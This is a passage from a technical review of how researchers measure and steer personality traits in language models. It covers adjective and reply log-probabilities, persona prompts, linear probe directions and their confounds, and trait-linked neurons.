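Researchers can also compare the probabilities of words that describe a person. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 and Mixtral models a personal story and asked for one adjective to describe its author. The prompt ended with an opening quotation mark so that an adjective would naturally follow. They recorded the log-probability of each of 100 adjectives that Lewis Goldberg had published as markers of the Big Five. When an adjective had several tokens, such as "sophisticated" in Llama 3 ("s", "oph", "istic" and "ated"), they added up the tokens' log-probabilities.

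Some adjectives are more probable than others whatever the story. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.3% and two in a billion. Suh and colleagues centred the data to remove such differences, which left a matrix X of relative log-probabilities with 208 stories as rows and 100 adjectives as columns. They then applied singular value decomposition:

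X = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a pattern of weights across the adjectives, and the matching column of U contains each story's score on that pattern. The values in Σ are the patterns' strengths. The patterns are ordered by how much variation they explain, and the first five together explained 74.3% of it.

Suh and colleagues matched these five patterns to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. On the stories used for the decomposition, the sign of a story's score on the first pattern gave the right level of extraversion in 90% of cases. Accuracy was lowest for neuroticism, at 73%. The adjectives matched the traits less well. "Careless" has the largest weight in the supposed extraversion pattern, and "disorganized" and "haphazard" are also among the top four. None of the ten adjectives with the highest weights in the openness pattern is a marker of openness;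 the top three are "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn".

A more serious problem is that the Big Five were already in the data. GPT-4 wrote the stories from instructions covering all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the five traits. The researchers who created the collection then removed stories that used trait words explicitly. The adjectives were also markers of the same five traits. The experiment shows that the probabilities respond to the five traits and group the adjectives roughly as people do, but it can't show that a model would arrive at five dimensions by itself. It also concerns how the model describes someone else rather than how it behaves.

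The probabilities did help predict traits. A regression on the adjectives' log-probabilities in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 identified the trait levels of new stories with an average accuracy of 91%, compared with 87% for a fine-tuned classifier and 70% for GPT-4 when asked directly. Because GPT-4 is a different model, the comparison with it doesn't isolate the benefit of using probabilities. In all four pairs of Llama models, the regression worked slightly better on the version without instruction tuning, so the models seem to learn which trait words fit a story mostly during pre-training. Questionnaires, by contrast, work better on instruction-tuned models, because untuned models answer them unreliably.

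Later work gives mixed support for a five-factor structure. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) ran a factor analysis of adjectives with simulated people. Its five factors are introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and provincialism, which together explain just under 20% of the variance. Extraversion is split in two, and none of the factors is clearly neuroticism. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) clustered 2,818 adjectives by their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and did not obtain a cohesive set of traits. Neither study repeats Suh and colleagues' method, so neither refutes their result. A fairer test would use stories by real people who had filled in a questionnaire, and adjectives not selected for their fit to the Big Five. *Implicit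 Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) cites Suh and colleagues' result in a study of how models represent the relations among traits. Researchers now also investigate this question in models' activations.

### The probability of a whole reply

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured the probabilities of whole replies, using 104 real queries with five possible replies each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if the ratings correlated with the raters' agreeableness at 0.3 or more. Song and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each reply, then averaged the totals for each trait. The model generated no text, so the score didn't depend on a judge or on random sampling.

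The researchers tested eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and ranked the five traits within each model. The rankings from a long and a short version of the BFI correlated at 0.77 on average. The ranking from reply probabilities correlated at only 0.26 with the long version and 0.11 with the short one. With only five traits to rank, the correlations for single models are very unstable. In the largest Qwen3 model, the ranking from reply probabilities correlated at 0.90 with the long version and 0.05 with the short one. The gap between the averages is more trustworthy, and it remained when the researchers corrected for reply length.

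Song and colleagues also tested whether items for the same trait received similar scores. On the long BFI, an item's trait explained 49% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained no more than chance. The questionnaire's advantage came partly from obvious wording. When they reworded every item to be less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", the share fell from 49% to 24%.

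This is good evidence that consistent questionnaire answers can come from recognising trait words. It is weaker evidence that the models have no consistent tendencies, because the log-probability of a reply depends on many things besides traits. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower the log-probability by 6.9, which could easily outweigh a preference for agreeable content. Each trait's score also comes from a different set of queries, and some queries have more predictable answers than others. A more sensitive test would compare a high-trait and a low-trait reply of equal length to the same query. The replies themselves are still informative, since those that expressed the same personal value received similar scores when Song and colleagues used people's ratings instead of model probabilities.

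### Thin evidence on entropy, and limited access

There is little direct evidence that the entropy of a model's output tracks a trait. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) connects entropy to personality scores, but it measures the entropy of the training text's vocabulary, not of the model's token probabilities. The study continued the pre-training of models on texts from different fields, gave them a personality test, and analysed samples of 200,000 tokens from the training texts. It suggests that complex sentences increase conscientiousness only if the vocabulary is repetitive and therefore has low entropy. A model trained on complex text with a varied vocabulary scored just 2.93 for conscientiousness. This explanation is speculative, because there is only one data point per field and there were five linguistic measures to choose from. Testing output entropy as a correlate would require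 checking whether it predicts the traits people see in ordinary replies, after controlling for subject and length.

Researchers outside the companies often can't run such tests on commercial models. When Toney-Wails and Wails did their experiments, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Toney-Wails and Wails combined all other tokens into one category, which makes the entropy slightly too low. The limit has little effect on the expected score on a five-point item, because an option outside the top 20 usually has a tiny probability. But that option's log-odds are unknown and could be very large in magnitude. The limit rules out Suh and colleagues' method, because most of the 100 adjectives would be missing from the list.

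For many reasoning models, even the top 20 token probabilities are unavailable. The error message for the GPT-5 series, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for parameters varies by model. When a company withholds both activations and probabilities, outside researchers can study only the generated text.

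### Changing style through token probabilities

The usual tool for analysing style is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as positive emotion, anger or pronouns. *LEX-EC* (2026) reviews research showing that, in people, the associations between these categories and personality are modest and depend on context. For example, extraverts tend to use more social and positive words, and people high in neuroticism tend to use more negative ones.

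Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tried to give models this kind of style by training them on human writing. They started from 846,304 Facebook posts with Big Five scores for the authors. For each trait, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on posts from the top and bottom thirds of the scores. This "expert" then influenced a 70-billion-parameter model while it wrote dialogue. At every token, they combined the scores that the two models gave to each word in the vocabulary:

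combined score = base score + γ × expert score

Adding scores before the softmax amounts to multiplying probabilities. If the base model gives "party" and "book" equal probability and the expert makes "party" four times as likely as "book", the combined model makes "party" twice as likely with γ at 0.5, the value they used, because 4 to the power of 0.5 is 2. This changes the style without directly changing the large model's activations, although each new word enters the context and affects later activations.

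The result was 100,000 short dialogues. Two graduate students compared 200 of the responses with ones from a large model that was only given a trait and its level in the prompt. On average, they judged that the new responses expressed the trait more clearly in 50% of cases and less clearly in 10%. A classifier also identified the intended trait level in 80% of posts completed by the experts and in 59% of posts by GPT-4o mini. But the classifier and the experts were trained on the same collection of posts, so the classifier may have relied on features peculiar to Facebook. When Li and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on student essays, its accuracy was only 50–60%, where guessing would give 50%. Cues to personality that work well in short posts are evidently harder to find in other kinds of writing.

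Li and colleagues then fine-tuned new models on the dialogues. On the BFI, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 5.0 when they requested high trait levels and 1.3 when they requested low ones. Simple prompts without fine-tuning produced 5.0 and 1.6, so training on human style made little difference to the questionnaire score.

### Word counts across conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) tested whether stylistic differences persist across different kinds of conversation. In each pair of agents, one received a persona prompt that set a single trait high or low, and the other received no persona prompt. The pairs made small talk, negotiated a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a fire, or discussed an upsetting experience. The researchers counted words in the LIWC categories that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to the Big Five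 in people.

The differences between high and low levels went in the same direction in all four settings, which on its face is good evidence of generalisation. Positive emotion words made up about 10.3% of the text from highly agreeable agents and 4.6% from disagreeable ones. Tentative words, a simple measure of hedging, made up about 1.8% of the text from agents low in conscientiousness, compared with 1.3% for those high in it.

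The figures are oddly uniform, however. Agreeable agents used practically the same share of positive words in an angry dispute as in friendly small talk, although personality showed less clearly in the dispute according to LLM ratings of the same dialogues. Agents high in neuroticism used fewer negative emotion words than those low in it (2.5% compared with 4.3% in small talk), and said "I" less often. The paper lists this as the expected direction, but Li and colleagues describe frequent negative words as a sign of neuroticism in people. The table's labels may be swapped, or its scores may measure emotional stability instead of neuroticism.

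Word counts are also a poor way to tell traits apart. In small talk, agents high in openness wrote 18.0 words per sentence and those low in it 14.0. The figures for extraversion were nearly the same, 17.6 and 14.2. A long sentence could therefore point to either trait, or to neither, since length also depends on the type of text. *LEX-EC* cites studies of large text collections showing that length, style and purpose vary together and are hard to separate. A longer, more formal reply may just reflect a more formal question.

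### Echoes of the persona prompt

A persona prompt can change word counts simply by supplying the words. Han, Kwon and Gratch described their highly agreeable agents as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic". An agent that merely repeated such adjectives could score higher on positive emotion without being more considerate.

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to answer personal questions in character. The prompt gave a trait score from 1 to 5 and described the trait. Eight people read 288 of the answers in total and highlighted the words and phrases that suggested a trait to them. The prompt was the source of 16% of the linguistic patterns in the texts.

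Echoing therefore occurs but doesn't account for most of what readers notice. The true share is probably higher than 16% if the analysis missed synonyms, since a model that has read "organised" may write "tidy". The figure also describes patterns in the text rather than how much echoing changes a trait score. A few repeated adjectives could strongly influence a LIWC category or a classifier.

Molchanova and colleagues found that models often expressed a middle level of a trait as if it were high or low, and that texts with a neutral score mostly used vocabulary that also appeared at the extremes. A vocabulary measure may therefore distinguish an introvert from an extravert but fail to distinguish a slightly warm reply from a very warm one. Differences in a model's default character are likely to be similarly subtle.

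Persona prompts can also inflate questionnaire scores by repeating the questionnaire's wording. Li and colleagues tried prompts made up of adjectives such as "talkative" and "assertive". In the 70-billion-parameter model, these produced BFI averages of 5.0 for high trait levels and 1.0 for low ones, which are the ends of the scale and slightly better than the results of training on 100,000 dialogues. But many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaire, so they considered simpler prompts a fairer comparison.

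In the life-story experiment of Wigler and colleagues, a search of about 2.3 million words found no sentence that nearly reproduced a questionnaire item, which rules out near-verbatim copying from the questionnaire. However, the model that wrote the stories had seen a written description of the person, not the questionnaire, so comparing the stories with that description would be a more relevant check. Researchers could also delete every prompt word and its close synonyms from the generated text before counting, to see how much of the difference between high and low levels remains.

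Behaviour other than word choice is harder to explain as the model repeating words from its prompt. In Han, Kwon and Gratch's refund negotiation, highly agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of their initial claim by the final turns, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. Repeating the word "kind" would not produce that concession. But the prompt also told the agreeable buyers to be "cooperative", so the result shows that the model can act on an instruction, but not how it would negotiate without one.

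## Reading traits from activations with linear directions

A persona prompt changes a model's activations as well as its words, and researchers have searched the activations for directions that follow a trait. Once they have a direction v, reading the trait from an activation h at the same layer takes one line of arithmetic:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, makes the reading independent of that length. Researchers usually find v either by subtracting the average activation for low-trait text from the average for high-trait text, or by fitting a regression that predicts graded trait scores from activations.

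### Subtracting one average from another

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used subtraction to find directions for four traits, including evil and humour, in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. For each trait they wrote opposing prompts, such as one to elicit evil behaviour and one to elicit harmless behaviour. A model without instruction tuning doesn't reliably follow instructions, so these prompts described a character named Alex and asked what Alex would do, for example with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Combining 20 questions with five phrasings of the prompt gave 100 replies per persona.

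An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers kept only the replies that passed a threshold on both. For each of these, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model had generated. Finally, they averaged over the replies on each side and subtracted. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the calculation as

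v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the replies that do and don't express the trait, n⁺ and n⁻ are their numbers, and h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of reply x.

Both sides answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out. Any other systematic difference between them stays in v. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as differences that often accompany the intended one. The instruction is another such difference, because the model can still attend to it while writing the reply.

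*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) shows how easily a probe can learn a difference unrelated to the trait. The researchers used 1,000 short first-person statements per trait, half expressing it and half expressing its opposite, and took activations from 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one set-up, the model's reply was the statement itself, such as "I like to see the best in others". In the other, the prompt asked whether the statement described the model, and the researchers filled in "Yes" or "No". Linear probes trained on the yes-or-no activations classified new examples perfectly for every trait, layer and model. Probes trained on the statements did so in only 0.60% of cases, although accuracy short of perfect can still be high. Blas and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the meanings of "Yes" and "No", which a probe can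 tell apart without any information about personality.

One remedy is to make the two sides of each pair as similar as possible. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, for example, both reactions begin with the same description of a situation.

The filtering step can also fail. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it refused to write evil replies, so there were no high-trait replies to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model still worked in the original, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has no direction for a trait.

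Even when some replies survive the filter, there may be too few to compute a reliable vector. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen activations vary so much that real differences between types of prompt can't be detected.

### How length can contaminate a direction

An invented model with only two numbers per activation shows how contamination works. The first number rises with the warmth of a reply and the second with its length. A researcher has two warm replies, A and B, and two cold ones, C and D:

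| Reply | Warmth score | Activation when lengths are balanced | Activation when warm replies are longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (5, 4) | (5, 6) |
| B | 4 | (4, 2) | (4, 3) |
| C | 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |
| D | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Average of A and B minus average of C and D | | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

With balanced lengths, the direction is (3, 0) and the reading is the first number in the activation. If the warm replies are longer, the direction becomes (3, 3), which points equally towards length and warmth. This direction still separates the four replies perfectly, but it gives a long, cold reply with the activation (1, 6) a reading of 4.9 and a short, warm reply with the activation (5, 1) a reading of only 4.2, compared with 1 and 5 using the direction (3, 0).

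This error is harder to notice in a real model, where none of the thousands of numbers has a label. Averaging over tokens doesn't prevent it, because the later parts of a long reply often contain things a short reply lacks, such as examples or a closing offer of help. The risk is realistic, since *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that replies written under a persona prompt were systematically longer than replies without one.

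Researchers can keep only pairs of similar length, as that study did by requiring a length ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, but strict matching can discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared maths problems with factual questions, and prompt length alone predicted the category very well. Matching the lengths almost exactly left just 20 examples, and a vector computed from so few could be too noisy to interpret.

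Another option is to use the same number of tokens from every reply. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of social bias, unfair answers averaged 25 tokens and fair ones 49. Scoring 12 tokens of every answer weakened the correlation under study from −0.96 to −0.71, but nearly all of the change came from losing examples rather than from the shorter window. Controlling for length can therefore change a result by changing which examples are included.

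A researcher who knows the unwanted direction can subtract it. In the invented model, removing the length component from (3, 3) gives (3, 0) again. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this with topic instead of length. The study took about 90% of the examples for each concept from one group of topics, then computed a direction by subtracting the average over all examples from the average for the concept. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction. Its steering score was 0.31, compared with 0.57 when the topics were balanced. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.58.

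Removing length completely may go too far, though. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* argues that if the persona prompt makes replies longer, length is part of the prompt's effect and not an outside influence. A considerate reply may be long because it contains more help, so subtracting everything associated with length would also remove some of the warmth. It is therefore useful to compute the direction both with and without removing length.

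### Fitting a direction to graded scores

Subtraction ignores the difference between a slightly warm reply and a very warm one. Regression uses it, by looking for weights w and a constant b that predict each score s from the activation a:

s = w · a + b + ε

where ε is the error. Least squares chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and w then serves as the trait direction.

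For the four replies in the table, regression gives w = (1, 0) in both columns. The first number predicts the score exactly, so length gets no weight even when the warm replies are longer. Regression has this advantage over subtraction only when length and warmth are not perfectly correlated. If the activations were (5, 5), (4, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1), the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would all predict the scores without error, so those four replies could not show which weights were wrong. With the weights (0, 1), a long, cold reply would get the highest warmth score.

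Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes this problem much worse. Many different directions usually fit the scores equally well unless there are more independent examples than numbers in the activation.

### Directions from 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression to find Big Five directions in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. They chose 406 characters from television series, films, games and books, such as Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. The model answered a 50-item questionnaire as each character and explained every answer. Its ratings gave each character five trait scores, and its explanations served as a description of the character. (The questionnaire measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.)

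The researchers then told the model to respond in a way that fit a description and gave it ten ordinary requests. Some requests, such as describing a difficult decision, left room for personality, while others, such as naming the primary colours, left little. At every layer, they recorded the activation of the last prompt token, the average over the prompt and the average over the reply. Before fitting the regression, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. They found that this made the regression more stable and gave the same directions across different prompts.

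Averaging the activations by score also left very few data points. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so its total score lies between 10 and 50 and can take at most 41 values. An activation in this model consists of 8,192 numbers, so the regression has 8,193 unknowns, counting the constant, and at most 41 equations. Such a regression almost always has an exact solution, even if the scores are random, so a close fit is not evidence that the model represents the trait. The averages also vary in reliability, since the average for a rare score may come from one character and the average for a common score from dozens.

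Frising and Balcells found that the directions for different traits overlapped little. This is also weak evidence, because randomly chosen directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a later study in which the Big Five directions depended on one another. Frising and Balcells had stronger evidence in their finding that directions for the same trait were reasonably similar whether they came from the prompt, its last token or the reply. But all of these directions came from runs with the same character descriptions, so the similarity could come from features of the characters unrelated to the trait.

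The descriptions do contain such features. Frising and Balcells gave two of them to ChatGPT-5, and its first guesses were Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley, each with a stated confidence of 95%. A regression could therefore learn to recognise characters, or the vocabulary of a particular series, and assign the right scores without finding a direction for the trait. A direct test would fit the directions on some characters and predict the scores of others, preferably from series not used in the fit. The study reports neither this test nor a comparison with shuffled scores.

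The scores are another weakness, because the same model produced the scores, the descriptions and the activations. Answering as Tony Soprano, it chose "Disagree" for eight of the ten agreeableness items. It disagreed both that he sympathises with others' feelings and that he isn't interested in other people's problems. Some of this may reflect a complicated character, but it also resembles the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. Frising and Balcells took the character names from an online character test, and using that test's scores as an independent baseline would make the result easier to trust.

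The best evidence for the directions comes from adjectives with known positive or negative associations with each trait. Frising and Balcells prompted the model to answer in keeping with an adjective and projected the activation of the last prompt token onto the trait directions. The positive and negative adjectives separated cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. The regression wasn't fitted on these prompts, so the directions must encode some of the meaning of trait words. The test doesn't show that the directions predict behaviour, since the adjective was in the prompt. It would also be useful to know whether the agreeableness direction separates "organised" from "careless", because if so, it may track whether a word is flattering.

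### What the directions did when added to the activations

Frising and Balcells also steered the model with their directions. They added a direction at the last prompt token in all layers, and the replies stayed coherent at strengths from about -0.4 to 0.4. The model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted ones ("I make friends easily") and five introverted ones ("I don't talk a lot"). Half of the ten statements were in the original questionnaire.

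The direction from the prompt average worked best. As its strength rose from negative to positive, the model's choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted statements. The direction from the reply average was less reliable, and the one from the last prompt token never completely reversed the model's preference. Last-token directions had separated trait words well in the adjective test, but this did not guarantee good control over the model's choices.

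When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength, and the model kept choosing extraverted statements. Steering also seemed to have little effect on open-ended text, such as accounts of a difficult decision. The researchers judged this only by reading the replies, and they acknowledge that personality may show too subtly in such text to be noticed this way.

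The weak effect on open text may be specific to their method. Blas and colleagues found that, in 11 of their 14 models, vectors computed by subtracting averages changed open-ended answers 3.6% to 16.4% more than an established prompting method did. They searched a much wider range of strengths and stopped when the text was no longer fluent. Whether steering can show that a direction causes a trait is a broader question that needs separate controls.

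### Checks on what a probe has learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In a control task, they gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label.

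A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's slightly higher score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses this definition of selectivity.

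A probe's control task has to allow the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example. Its probes predicted which activations from a chain of reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gave all activations from the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which left position as informative as before. The probes beat this second control for all 50 combinations in the main text, so they had learned more than position.

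A probe could predict a fictional character's trait score by identifying the character instead of detecting the trait. To check for this, researchers could give each character a random score, keep it the same across all ten requests, train the probe on these scores, and test it on new requests involving the same characters. If it predicts the random scores nearly as well as the real ones, it mainly identifies the characters. Shuffling the real scores among characters from the same series would then show whether the probe can do more than identify the series.

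Shuffling all the training labels is a weaker check. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this tests whether a probe's accuracy depends on a real link between labels and activations, rather than on how often each label occurs or on the fitting procedure. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words in the text, so a probe that relies entirely on obvious trait words will still pass.

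*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, about the level of guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the text, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached 54.6%. The probe therefore beat the shuffled-label baseline by 53 points but the word-based classifier by only 9. A study of traits that reports only the comparison with shuffled labels could exaggerate its result to the same extent.

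Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also make noise look like a finding. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 for guessing). With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer in one model reached 0.622. The probes trained on real labels scored higher, at 0.71 to 0.77, but noise could be mistaken for a smaller effect if the best real layer were compared with the average shuffled one.

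### Where in the network traits appear

In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at every layer of 11 open models with about 6 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model to take on one of three personalities (neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness) and give its opinion of something, such as the island of Murano. Each probe predicted the personality from the activation of the last prompt token.

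Ju and colleagues measured how much the activation reduced the probe's uncertainty about the personality. With three equally common labels, the maximum reduction is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.099. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the reduction averaged 0.42 in the first four of its 32 layers, 0.88 in the next four and 1.04 in the four after that. It stayed at about 1.10, the maximum, in the remaining 20 layers. Most of the other models showed a similar rise, and Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers.

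The label is a word in the prompt and the probe reads a later token, so attention must carry information about the label to that token before the probe can use it. A simpler explanation for the rise could be that it shows where in the network this happens. A good control would be to put three made-up words in the same place in the prompt. If the curve looked the same, it would reflect how models pass on words from an instruction rather than personality.

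Ju and colleagues also used the probes to edit replies. At each layer and token, they shifted the activation just far enough for the probe to predict a different personality from the one in the prompt, and a separate classifier labelled the resulting text. The probes had decoded the three personality labels almost perfectly, but editing with them was less reliable. In Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, it turned agreeable replies into neurotic ones in 45% of cases, but neurotic replies into agreeable ones in only 2%. In Llama 3.1, one reply edited towards agreeableness called Murano "a lovely place" but still described the model's own "nervous smile".

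*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest signal later, in the final third of the layers. The researchers studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read statements that did or didn't fit a persona, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", rather than playing the persona themselves. The researchers took the activation of each statement's last token, reduced it to a few dimensions and measured how far apart the two groups were.

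Late layers of Llama 3 separate the groups of statements best, but much of the separation is present almost from the start, perhaps because many statements contain words that reveal the trait. For each of the Big Five, the distance between the centres of the groups grew from about 0.4 near the start of the network to more than 27 in the last layer. But activations tend to grow longer as each layer adds to the residual stream, and that alone increases distances. The silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, avoids this problem by comparing distances within groups to distances between them. It rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 in the early layer to between 0.79 and 0.81 in the last.

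Cintas and colleagues also looked for the entries of the last-layer activation that best marked each trait. When they used these entries to pick out statements that fit a trait from those that didn't, more than 94% of the selected statements were correct for each of the Big Five. When they tried to tell one trait from the other four, 90% were correct for neuroticism but only 42% to 57% for the rest. Neuroticism is the only one of the five that most people consider undesirable, so the method may have detected whether a statement was flattering more easily than which trait it expressed.

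The layer depths reported in these studies are hard to compare because the models read different texts and the researchers used different measures. Harada and Hamada found high accuracy just a fifth of the way through the network when the task was to sort questionnaire items by trait. Even within one study, the choice of measure can change which layer ranks highest. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy it can reach on arbitrary labels, was higher on the second (31.4 points compared with 26.0). To locate a trait in a network, researchers would need to use the same text and token position at every layer and compare selectivity instead of accuracy.

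## Neurons and sparse features linked to traits

A trait direction usually draws on all of the thousands of entries in an activation, so finding one doesn't identify a component specific to warmth or extraversion. Researchers have looked for such components among the neurons of the feed-forward blocks and among sparse features, which a second network extracts from the activations. If a trait depended on only a few neurons or features, researchers could name them, monitor them during a conversation and switch them off.

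### Scoring a neuron for selectivity

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 neurons in the feed-forward block of each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. To find those linked to a trait, researchers need to score how differently each neuron responds when the trait is present.

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, used a score that most later work on trait neurons starts from. With ChatGPT, they produced 180,000 pairs of a personality description and a question about a difficult everyday situation, 36,000 for each of the Big Five. The model answered in character, as someone either high or low in the trait. For every neuron, they calculated the share of generated tokens on which its value was above zero, and subtracted one share from the other:

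δ = share of tokens in high-trait replies − share of tokens in low-trait replies

A neuron active on 46% of the tokens in agreeable replies and 31% of those in disagreeable ones has a δ of 15 percentage points. Deng and colleagues assigned a neuron to the high or low end of a trait if the difference was more than 10 points. The score has the same weakness as subtracting average activations. A neuron that responds to questions or first-person pronouns will qualify if those are common enough in one set of replies and rare in the other.

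Harada and Hamada scored neurons by average precision instead. They sorted questionnaire statements by a neuron's value and checked whether the statements about one trait came first. Suppose three statements are about extraversion and come first, second and fourth. The share of extraversion statements so far is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at those positions, so the neuron's average precision is the mean of these, about 0.92. A perfect ordering scores 1. With 12 extraversion statements among 60, a random ordering scores about 0.25 on average.

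### Twenty thousand neurons for one trait

Deng and colleagues found around 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama 3, about 4% of the total. To make the model more agreeable, they raised the values of the neurons for high agreeableness and set any positive values of the neurons for low agreeableness to zero. The increase depended on the difference δ, so a neuron with a δ of 30 points got about twice the boost, relative to its usual range, as one with a δ of 10 points.

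ChatGPT then rated how strongly the replies expressed the intended trait, with the scores for the high and low ends adding up to a maximum of 10. The neuron method and a detailed persona prompt both averaged 9.43, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61. Five people who ranked the replies also placed the neuron method and the detailed prompt almost level, so changing the neurons controls how the model plays a character about as well as prompting does.

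Changing 20,000 random neurons would probably not make a model reliably more agreeable. But a small part of the selected set might produce the whole effect, with the rest included only because they respond to something that accompanies agreeable text. One reason to suspect this is that the selected neurons were most numerous in the deeper layers, yet changing the middle layers had the greatest effect for agreeableness and neuroticism, the two traits that Deng and colleagues tested layer by layer.

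Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, tried to identify the neurons that matter. They kept only neurons with a large standardised difference between high-trait and low-trait text (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) as well as a large absolute difference. In the same model, this left about 700 neurons for each end of a trait, compared with 10,000 to 32,000 under the original method. The combined trait score fell only from 9.43 to 9.11, but fluency, on the same scale, fell from 9.86 to 9.08, so the smaller set wasn't simply the larger one with irrelevant neurons removed.

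Changing the smaller set of neurons reduced the model's accuracy in maths less than changing the larger set. The unmodified model solved 75.4% of a set of school maths problems. When Zheng and colleagues raised a trait, accuracy fell on average by 16.0 points with the original method and 10.3 with their own. When they lowered a trait, it fell on average by 40.8 points with the original method and 5.1 with their own. On general knowledge questions, however, changing the smaller set did slightly more damage. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many of the original neurons serve both personality and general abilities, which is plausible, but their evidence is mixed.

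The size of the damage is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues had tested the same model on the same maths problems, and their largest drop in accuracy was 4.1 points, which came from lowering openness. The other paper reports a drop of 66.0 points for lowering openness at the same strength setting. Differences in the prompts or in how the researchers extracted the answers might explain the gap, but neither paper resolves it.

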